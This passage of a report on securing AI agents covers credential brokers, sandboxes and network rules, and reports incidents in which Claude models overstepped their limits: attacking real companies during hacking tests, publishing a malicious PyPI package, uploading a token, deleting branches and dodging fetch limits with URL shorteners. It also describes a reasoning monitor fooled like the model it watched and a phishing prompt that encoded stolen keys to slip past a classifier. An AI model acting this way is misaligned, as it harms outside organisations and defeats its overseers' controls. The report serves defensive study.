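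An administrator reviewing an allow list therefore has to consider what a program could do at each host with someone else's login, even if the company trusts the host's owner.

Anthropic fixed the fault with a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something, since the machine's allow list wouldn't apply to a fetch that starts outside it. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

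Because the check runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained full control of the machine might be able to tamper with it. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover, because they work from outside the machine's operating system. The fix is also hard to copy, because Anthropic issues the tokens and runs the API, while a company that allows github.com controls neither GitHub's logins nor what GitHub accepts.

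The report shows that the route worked and explains why, but it doesn't mention any customer who lost files this way. Anthropic also treats the case as a warning about custom components, because its own proxy failed while widely used parts, such as the virtual machine software, did not. However, the proxy applied its rule correctly, so a well-tested commercial proxy with the same list would also have let the files through.

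### A theft that the user asked for

In the phishing exercise of February 2026, the main protection was Claude's judgement of what its user wanted. This did not help, because the user, an employee, had pasted in the attacker's instructions.

Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. The employee didn't ask why a setup job needed to send keys to an unknown server. Some contractors surely would have, but a company can't rely on the next person to ask.

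Auto mode, which Anthropic launched the following month, prohibits exfiltration even when the user asks for it. But the instructions in the exercise were to encode the credentials before sending them, which makes the theft harder for a classifier to recognise.

A file rule that blocked `~/.aws` would have stopped the theft at the first step if it covered both the file tool and the scripts Claude runs. A host rule would have stopped the upload if it blocked unlisted hosts instead of prompting the employee to approve them.

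After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt might steer them too. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

With 24 successes in 25 runs, the true success rate for the same prompt, model and setup could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. The exercise is much weaker evidence of how often employees fall for such an email, because Anthropic reports one person who did and doesn't say how many the researcher tried.

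### Settings that took effect before the trust question

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. This protects people who open a stranger's project, because the project's settings file can define hooks, which run automatically.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had answered the trust question. In the most direct case, a developer could download a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file could define a hook containing an attacker's command. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before it showed the trust question, so the command ran before the developer had agreed to anything. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the user had answered.

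Because hooks run outside the sandbox, the attacker's command could have read any file the developer could read and sent it anywhere. The command also didn't come from the model, so there was no tool call to trigger a permission prompt or an approval classifier.

The fix makes Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust question before it processes and runs any of a project's configuration except deny rules. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine as they would treat a request from the internet. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that checks also cover startup.

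The new order doesn't protect a developer who accepts, because the project's hooks can then run. Somebody who has just downloaded a project to work on it has an obvious reason to accept. Inspecting unfamiliar code with an agent is safer in a container or a virtual machine that holds no credentials.

These faults are easier to prove than a model's misbehaviour. Claude might follow a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, but an affected version of Claude Code would have run the hook every time. One working demonstration therefore proves the fault exists, but not that anyone used it against real developers.

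### An uploaded token

An AI agent uploaded an Anthropic engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. No attacker was involved. Anthropic mentions the case in a single clause, attributes it to an overeager model, and doesn't say which protections were on at the time.

The upload went to an internal cluster that engineers' agents have good reasons to contact, so a host rule or a ban on sending data outside the company probably wouldn't have stopped it. The possible harm depended on who else could read the token there, since they might have been able to act on GitHub as the engineer. Keeping the token away from the agent, for example with a credential broker, is a more dependable protection.

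Anthropic built auto mode partly to catch actions like this one, but its classifier still misses some of them. The same log includes two incidents that hiding secret files might not have prevented. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. In the other, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

Anthropic saw similar behaviour before it released Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's report on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal trials. Anthropic says Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to finish a task. The company expects more capable models to make fewer plain mistakes but be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. If that is right, gaps in path and host rules will matter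 more as models improve, even if the models have no harmful aim.

### Security tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises where the incidents happened. These exercises were supposed to run without internet access, and Claude was told in the prompt that it had none. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

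Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open without either company knowing. The only remaining protection was a false sentence in the prompt, which may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data.

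Anthropic eventually found four incidents:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target; took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Described the company as real in its reasoning, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems ran, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
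| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs against the same company, and each of the other incidents was a single run. The malicious package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

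Two of the incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its fictional target and looked for another way. Davidovich and colleagues saw the same persistence in agents that met a blocked host, but those agents faced real limits. In the two incidents, nothing stopped Claude from continuing its search on the open internet.

Anthropic's incidents might have stayed hidden if OpenAI hadn't disclosed one of its own. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found three incidents. The first two affected organisations it contacted hadn't noticed anything.

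That review missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further case of similar severity.

Anthropic also revised part of its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had treated the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September, it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection,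 and admits that it relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The case for a network rule is just as strong after the revision. The models used an open path and didn't have to break out of anything, so Anthropic has good grounds to believe that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The OpenAI case shows that isolation can also fail.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning also convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier. It also shows that a monitor can fail in the same way as the model it watches, whereas blocking a connection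 doesn't depend on what the model writes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. This was the institute's normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Checking for misconfigurations would not have prevented this, because the access was intentional. The institute has since dropped internet access as a standard part of these tests.

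### The network policy that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, describes the conditions under which it restarted them. By default, a test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

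Anthropic asks its outside testers to follow the same practices when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Several of the practices answer particular faults in the July cases:

- The prompt has to say which targets and actions are in scope, and it has to forbid internet access instead of claiming that none exists.
- Testers have to confirm that the exercise is solvable, because an agent with an unreachable target tends to look elsewhere.
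- Before the real runs, the model itself tries to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.
- A monitor follows each run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. The block didn't prevent the incidents in the table because they happened in Irregular's environment, which it didn't cover.

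The August policy still allowed tests with internet access if testers could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope. In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut applies to all evaluations until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. This makes the tests less realistic, since they can't show how a model behaves on the live web.

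Southern links the decision to new cases in which Claude misused real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to avoid limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the summer's incidents.

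The form is another case where the host provided more than the task required, since a rule that lets an agent read a website usually lets it submit the site's forms as well. The shorteners redirect a short address to a longer one, so a limit that checks only the address Claude requests may not cover the page it reaches. Anthropic withheld the details of these cases to protect the organisations involved, so it's hard to say which rule would have stopped each one.

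Outsiders have found gaps in the same kind of limit. In July, Willison (2026) described a hole that Ayush Paul found in the web tool of Claude's ordinary chat product. The tool may open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. This rule is meant to stop an attacker from getting Claude to put private information into an address the attacker chose. Paul found a way to extract such information anyway, including what Claude remembered from the user's past conversations.

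### How much a case report can show

A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and can identify the gap that allowed it. The Cowork leak, for example, was enough to show that a hostname check does not distinguish between accounts. Claims about what would have prevented a failure are usually less certain. Anthropic tested some of them, for instance by running its monitors on the July transcripts, but others rest only on reasoning. Explanations of why a model acted as it did are even less certain, and Anthropic revised its own within six weeks.

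Case reports can't show how often such failures happen. Most of the reports above come from Anthropic, which chose which failures to describe and in how much detail. Its larger number of published failures doesn't show that Claude fails more often than other agents, because a company that never searched its records, or searched them and didn't publish what it found, would look safer.

Many failures probably also leave no obvious trace. Anthropic says that after a successful prompt injection, the log may show only an authorised request. Isolation can hide evidence too. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic's exported logs give administrators a record only afterwards, not in real time.

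A few of the reports include totals, but these don't give a general rate either. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute's tests found nine in 43, or about one in five. Every run in the UK tests had a working connection, but some of those in Anthropic's review may never have had one. Both totals come from models that had been told to hack and were running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but estimating how often it happens there would require searching ordinary sessions, including those in which nobody noticed a problem.

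## Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment

The agent that uploaded an Anthropic engineer's GitHub token could do so only because it could read the token. A file rule can hide a token, but only if it covers every route to the file. Anthropic points out that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter. The alternative is therefore to keep the token outside the agent's environment and have a credential broker add it to approved requests.

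The deployment job described earlier failed once the developer hid the cloud credential file. A broker would let the script use the credential without reading it. Many agents still run without this protection. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables.

### One request through a broker

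Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes its broker, which is called Agent Proxy. Suppose an employee asks Claude in a Slack channel to chart last week's signups, and the figures are in the company's data warehouse:

1. An administrator has already saved a key for the warehouse in a credential store and named the hosts that may receive it. The settings page never displays the key again.
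2. The employee's message starts a session in a new sandbox, which doesn't contain the key.
3. Claude sends a query to the warehouse without the key. The query has to pass through Agent Proxy, outside the sandbox.
4. Agent Proxy finds that the destination matches the warehouse's rule, takes the key from the store and adds it to the request.
5. The warehouse accepts the key and answers. Claude receives the figures and posts the chart in the channel.

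If a host is on an allow list but has no key of its own, Agent Proxy forwards the request without a key. It blocks requests to all other hosts.

Checking the destination matters as much as hiding the key. If a broker added the key to requests for any destination, an agent could address a request to an attacker's server, and the broker would send the key there.

### Deployed brokers and the keys that stay readable

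In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy acts as the broker for Git. According to Anthropic, the Git program in the virtual machine logs in to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the credential and the request, then attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub. Code in the virtual machine can read the limited credential, but that credential is for the proxy, not for GitHub.

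A user can undo this protection by putting their own GitHub token in an environment variable. As of July 2026, Anthropic passed such a token unchanged into the virtual machine, where any command could read it. Anyone else who used the same cloud environment could also read it.

In July, cloud sessions also had no safe place for other keys, and Anthropic warned users not to put them in environment variables. By December, Anthropic had added network secrets, which sessions can use but not read. After a request leaves the virtual machine, a proxy adds the key if the request is going to a host the user has listed. Sessions can still read environment variables, so a team that stored keys there has to move them.

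Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a session token with narrower rights, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's login. Anthropic's fix for the file leak checks this same token. But local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine, so this setup doesn't keep credentials away from them.

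OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends that companies running its agents on their own machines keep third-party credentials outside the environment and route requests through a broker where possible. The company has to set up the broker itself. The environment also needs a key to connect to OpenAI, and code the agent writes can read that key. OpenAI limits the damage by restricting the key to connecting environments.

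| Environment | Kept outside | Still readable inside |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Code cloud session | The real GitHub token; network secrets | The limited Git credential; environment variables, including any token the user puts there |
| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | Credentials in the computer's keychain | The session token; any secrets in the folder the user has chosen |
| OpenAI agent on a company's machine | The application's main OpenAI key; other keys if the company sets up a broker | The restricted connection key; any secret the company passes in |
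| Claude Tag in a Slack channel | Keys that an administrator has saved | None of those keys |

OpenAI warns that a secrets manager doesn't replace a broker. A secrets manager stores keys safely, but if it passes a key into the agent's environment, the agent's code can read the key.

Redaction is also weaker than keeping credentials outside the agent's environment. Cursor's *Security & Network* describes secrets that the product removes from the model's tool calls and saved transcripts and blocks from being committed. This helps prevent accidental leaks, but redaction alone doesn't stop the programs an agent runs from reading a secret.

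### Terok's vault and git gate

Terok, open-source software from two German research centres, runs each coding task in its own container. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* treats the agent and everything it writes as untrusted. Terok's credential vault stores keys on the host computer, encrypted with the computer's security chip if it has one, and adds them to requests leaving the container.

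The vault also protects the model provider's key, which is awkward to hide because the agent's own program needs it for every message. Terok keeps the key from the program and swaps in the real one as each message leaves.

For Git, Terok goes further than Claude Code's cloud proxy. Before a task starts, Terok copies the project's repository to a separate repository on the host, called the git gate. The agent can commit, merge and push there freely but can't reach the original. The user reviews the result and decides what to forward. The agent never has a Git login that could be stolen or misused to publish code.

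The user still has to notice bad code in that review. Terok's designers admit that this isn't trivial, especially if an agent deliberately hides something. They argue that reviewing a finished result takes less effort than approving each step, which fits Zhao's estimate of how many prompts a separate copy saves. But they describe only the design and the software and report no attack tests or speed measurements, so Terok is evidence that such a system can be built, but not of how well it resists attack.

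### Airlock's separate supervisor

A broker protects a key only while the agent can't take over the broker. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer's own operating system.

The agent receives fake credentials. When it makes a request, the supervisor checks the destination and method, replaces the fake credential with the real one and opens the connection. The supervisor also controls access to files. If the agent breaks out of its container and takes over the surrounding virtual machine, the real credentials are still in a separate virtual machine. If the agent found another route to the network, it would still have only the fake credentials.

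Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with the supervisor in the agent's virtual machine and then in its own:

| Average per task | One virtual machine | Airlock | Increase |
| - | - | - | - |
| Total time | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 7% |
| Time spent on the local machine | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 33% |

Users would notice only the 7%, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The figures are approximate because no processor with the required features was on sale, so the researchers used a development board that imitates those features.

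They didn't attack the system or check whether the agent's answers were correct. The claim that credentials stay safe after a takeover is based on an analysis of the design, which assumes the firmware and supervisor have no exploitable faults.

### A test of whether the key stays hidden

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for exposed keys. The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, a vault that adds keys to an agent's requests. They ran 16 checks from inside the agent's sandbox, and the vault gave the expected result in all of them.

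The researchers found no keys in environment variables or common file locations. They also contacted three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, and no key appeared in the replies. Because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing, they confirmed that a GitHub request succeeded even though the program sending it had no key.

The echo test shows that the vault didn't send the key to unapproved hosts, but not what happens when an approved host sends the key back. The researchers also didn't test redirects from an approved host to another, or an approved host that an attacker controls. Sixteen checks by the product's maker are a useful functional test, but they don't give a failure rate.

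### Misuse, leaks and attacks on the broker

A broker prevents an agent from taking a key, but the agent can still use the key through the broker. If the key can delete a repository and the broker's rules allow the request, a misled agent can delete the repository without seeing the key. At PocketOS, a broker could have kept the agent from finding the token in an unrelated file. But if the agent had connected to the hosting provider through a broker that held the same broad token, it could still have deleted the database.

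Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding their vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while that for a key with excessive rights fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Still, the small change for excessive rights makes sense because a vault doesn't change what a service lets a key do.

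Sharing a key through an agent can also give more people access to what the key opens. In Claude Tag, everyone in a channel can use the connections that an administrator has attached to it, and by default anyone in the Slack workspace can use Claude in channels. An employee with no login for the company's data warehouse could therefore get its data by asking in a channel that is connected to it. Administrators have to treat membership of that channel as access to the warehouse.

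Services can also return secrets. The broker puts the key in a request's headers, and Abdollahi and colleagues mention services that repeat those headers in their response, as a badly designed error page might. The broker would then pass the key to the agent. An agent might also request an application's settings from a hosting provider and receive a database password among them. A broker could search responses for the keys it added, but it would miss a password it had never stored.

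The broker is also an attractive target because it holds many keys. Kenney and colleagues cite the example of Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their hosted applications. It told affected users to replace their keys. The disclosure doesn't show that the intruder took or used all of the secrets.

Attackers have also targeted software that people use as a broker. Anthropic lists LiteLLM, which passes requests to model providers, as an existing proxy that can add credentials. Terok's designers cite a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 that tried to steal such credentials. So a company that adopts a broker has to update and monitor it as carefully as a password store.

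An attacker who takes over an agent gains much less when a broker holds the agent's credentials. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that keeps each agent's credentials in a separate container next to it. The attacker can send requests through that container but can't copy the credentials and use them elsewhere. The container also limits the rate, size and destination of requests, which slows misuse.

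### Narrow and short-lived tokens

The rights attached to a key decide how much harm each of these failures can do. Suppose an agent only needs to read one private repository on GitHub. The company could give the broker a key with full rights to an account, or a token that can only read that repository and expires after an hour:

| What goes wrong | Key to the full account | One-hour, read-only token for one repository |
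| - | - | - |
| A misled agent misuses the broker | It can change or delete anything the account controls | It can read one repository |
| A service repeats the credential in a response, and someone steals it | The thief has full access until somebody revokes the key | The thief can read one repository for up to an hour |
| An attacker breaks into the broker | The attacker takes a lasting key to the account | The attacker takes the token and possibly the means to get new ones |

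Narrowing a token's rights helps in every row, but making it expire helps mainly against theft. A misled agent can do its damage in seconds, and the broker will supply a new token when the old one expires. A broker usually needs a longer-lived credential to get new tokens, so an attacker who breaks in may keep access beyond the hour.

The narrow token doesn't protect the repository's contents. A misled agent can read private code and upload it to an allowed host, so a company still needs host rules.

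Either the broker or the service can enforce limits on a key. A broker such as Agent Proxy can restrict a key to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests. This is useful when a service offers only broad keys, but the restrictions don't apply if somebody steals the key and contacts the service directly. Limits that the service enforces still apply after a theft.

Short-lived tokens also help where a company can't use a broker. For sessions on a company's own machines, Anthropic describes start-up scripts that create temporary credentials limited to the person who started the session. The agent can read these credentials, but a stolen one soon expires.

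Some researchers want to tie each use of a key more closely to its purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares ordinary keys, which work for anyone who has them, with tokens that work only if the sender also proves it holds a second, private key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. But the proof doesn't show that the agent is using the token for an authorised purpose.

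In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a local broker that offers the agent a few narrowly defined actions instead of general access to a service. They have built a prototype but have only planned its evaluation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes storing a separate key for each service in protected hardware and having a person approve individual actions. That could stop some misuse, but frequent approvals would cause the same fatigue that makes permission prompts unreliable.

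### Programs that expect a key

Many programs won't send a request unless they find a key on the machine, so a common solution is to give them a placeholder. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes how Google's hosted Gemini agents give GitHub's command-line tool the word "dummy" as its token. A proxy then replaces it with the real token in requests to GitHub. Claude Code's cloud sessions use the placeholder `proxy-injected` in the same way.

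Placeholders work when a program sends its key with the request, but not when it uses the key in a calculation. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require a signature computed from the secret key and the request, so a program with a fake key produces an invalid signature. Anthropic has Agent Proxy sign these requests instead, but only for addresses under `amazonaws.com`, so a company that puts its own domain name in front of an Amazon service can't use this method.

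Agent Proxy also carries only web traffic, so it doesn't support SSH or most direct database connections. Docker's *Credentials* describes a way to use SSH keys from a sandbox. Programs inside can request signatures from the host but can't read or copy the private key. This prevents theft of the key, but any program in the sandbox can request a signature, including one that an attacker has planted.

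Setup mistakes can stop work even when they expose nothing. In the Corvic test, a request to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service required it in the web address. An administrator has to get such details right for each service. The broker usually also has to decrypt encrypted requests, which brings the certificate problems described earlier. Anthropic suggests avoiding decryption with a custom tool outside the sandbox that takes a plain instruction from the agent and makes the authenticated request, but somebody then has to write and maintain a tool for each service.

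A broker also has to cover every way an agent can run a command. In OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, the proxy that adds secrets is off by default and covers only commands that run through OpenClaw's central program. It doesn't cover commands run in Codex's own shell, for example.

### Less for security teams to see

Cowork's virtual machine keeps the agent away from the user's credentials, but it also hides the agent's commands from the company's security team. The company's security software detects the virtual machine as a single program and can't monitor what happens inside it. This may be reason enough for a company that has to monitor all its machines not to allow Cowork.

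A broker restores some visibility into what the agent does because it can log every request that uses a credential. In Claude Tag, each connected service also logs the agent's actions under a separate account, so investigators can distinguish them from an employee's. Neither log records what the agent did with local files before it made the request.

Airlock's supervisor logs network connections and file access, and stores the records with an outside service that doesn't allow changes to earlier entries. Each new encrypted web connection waits until its record is stored, which takes about a quarter of a second. In the tests, this logging added another 4% to the average task time. To save space, Airlock combines the reads and writes for each open file into one record, and it doesn't log calculations that stay in the agent's memory.
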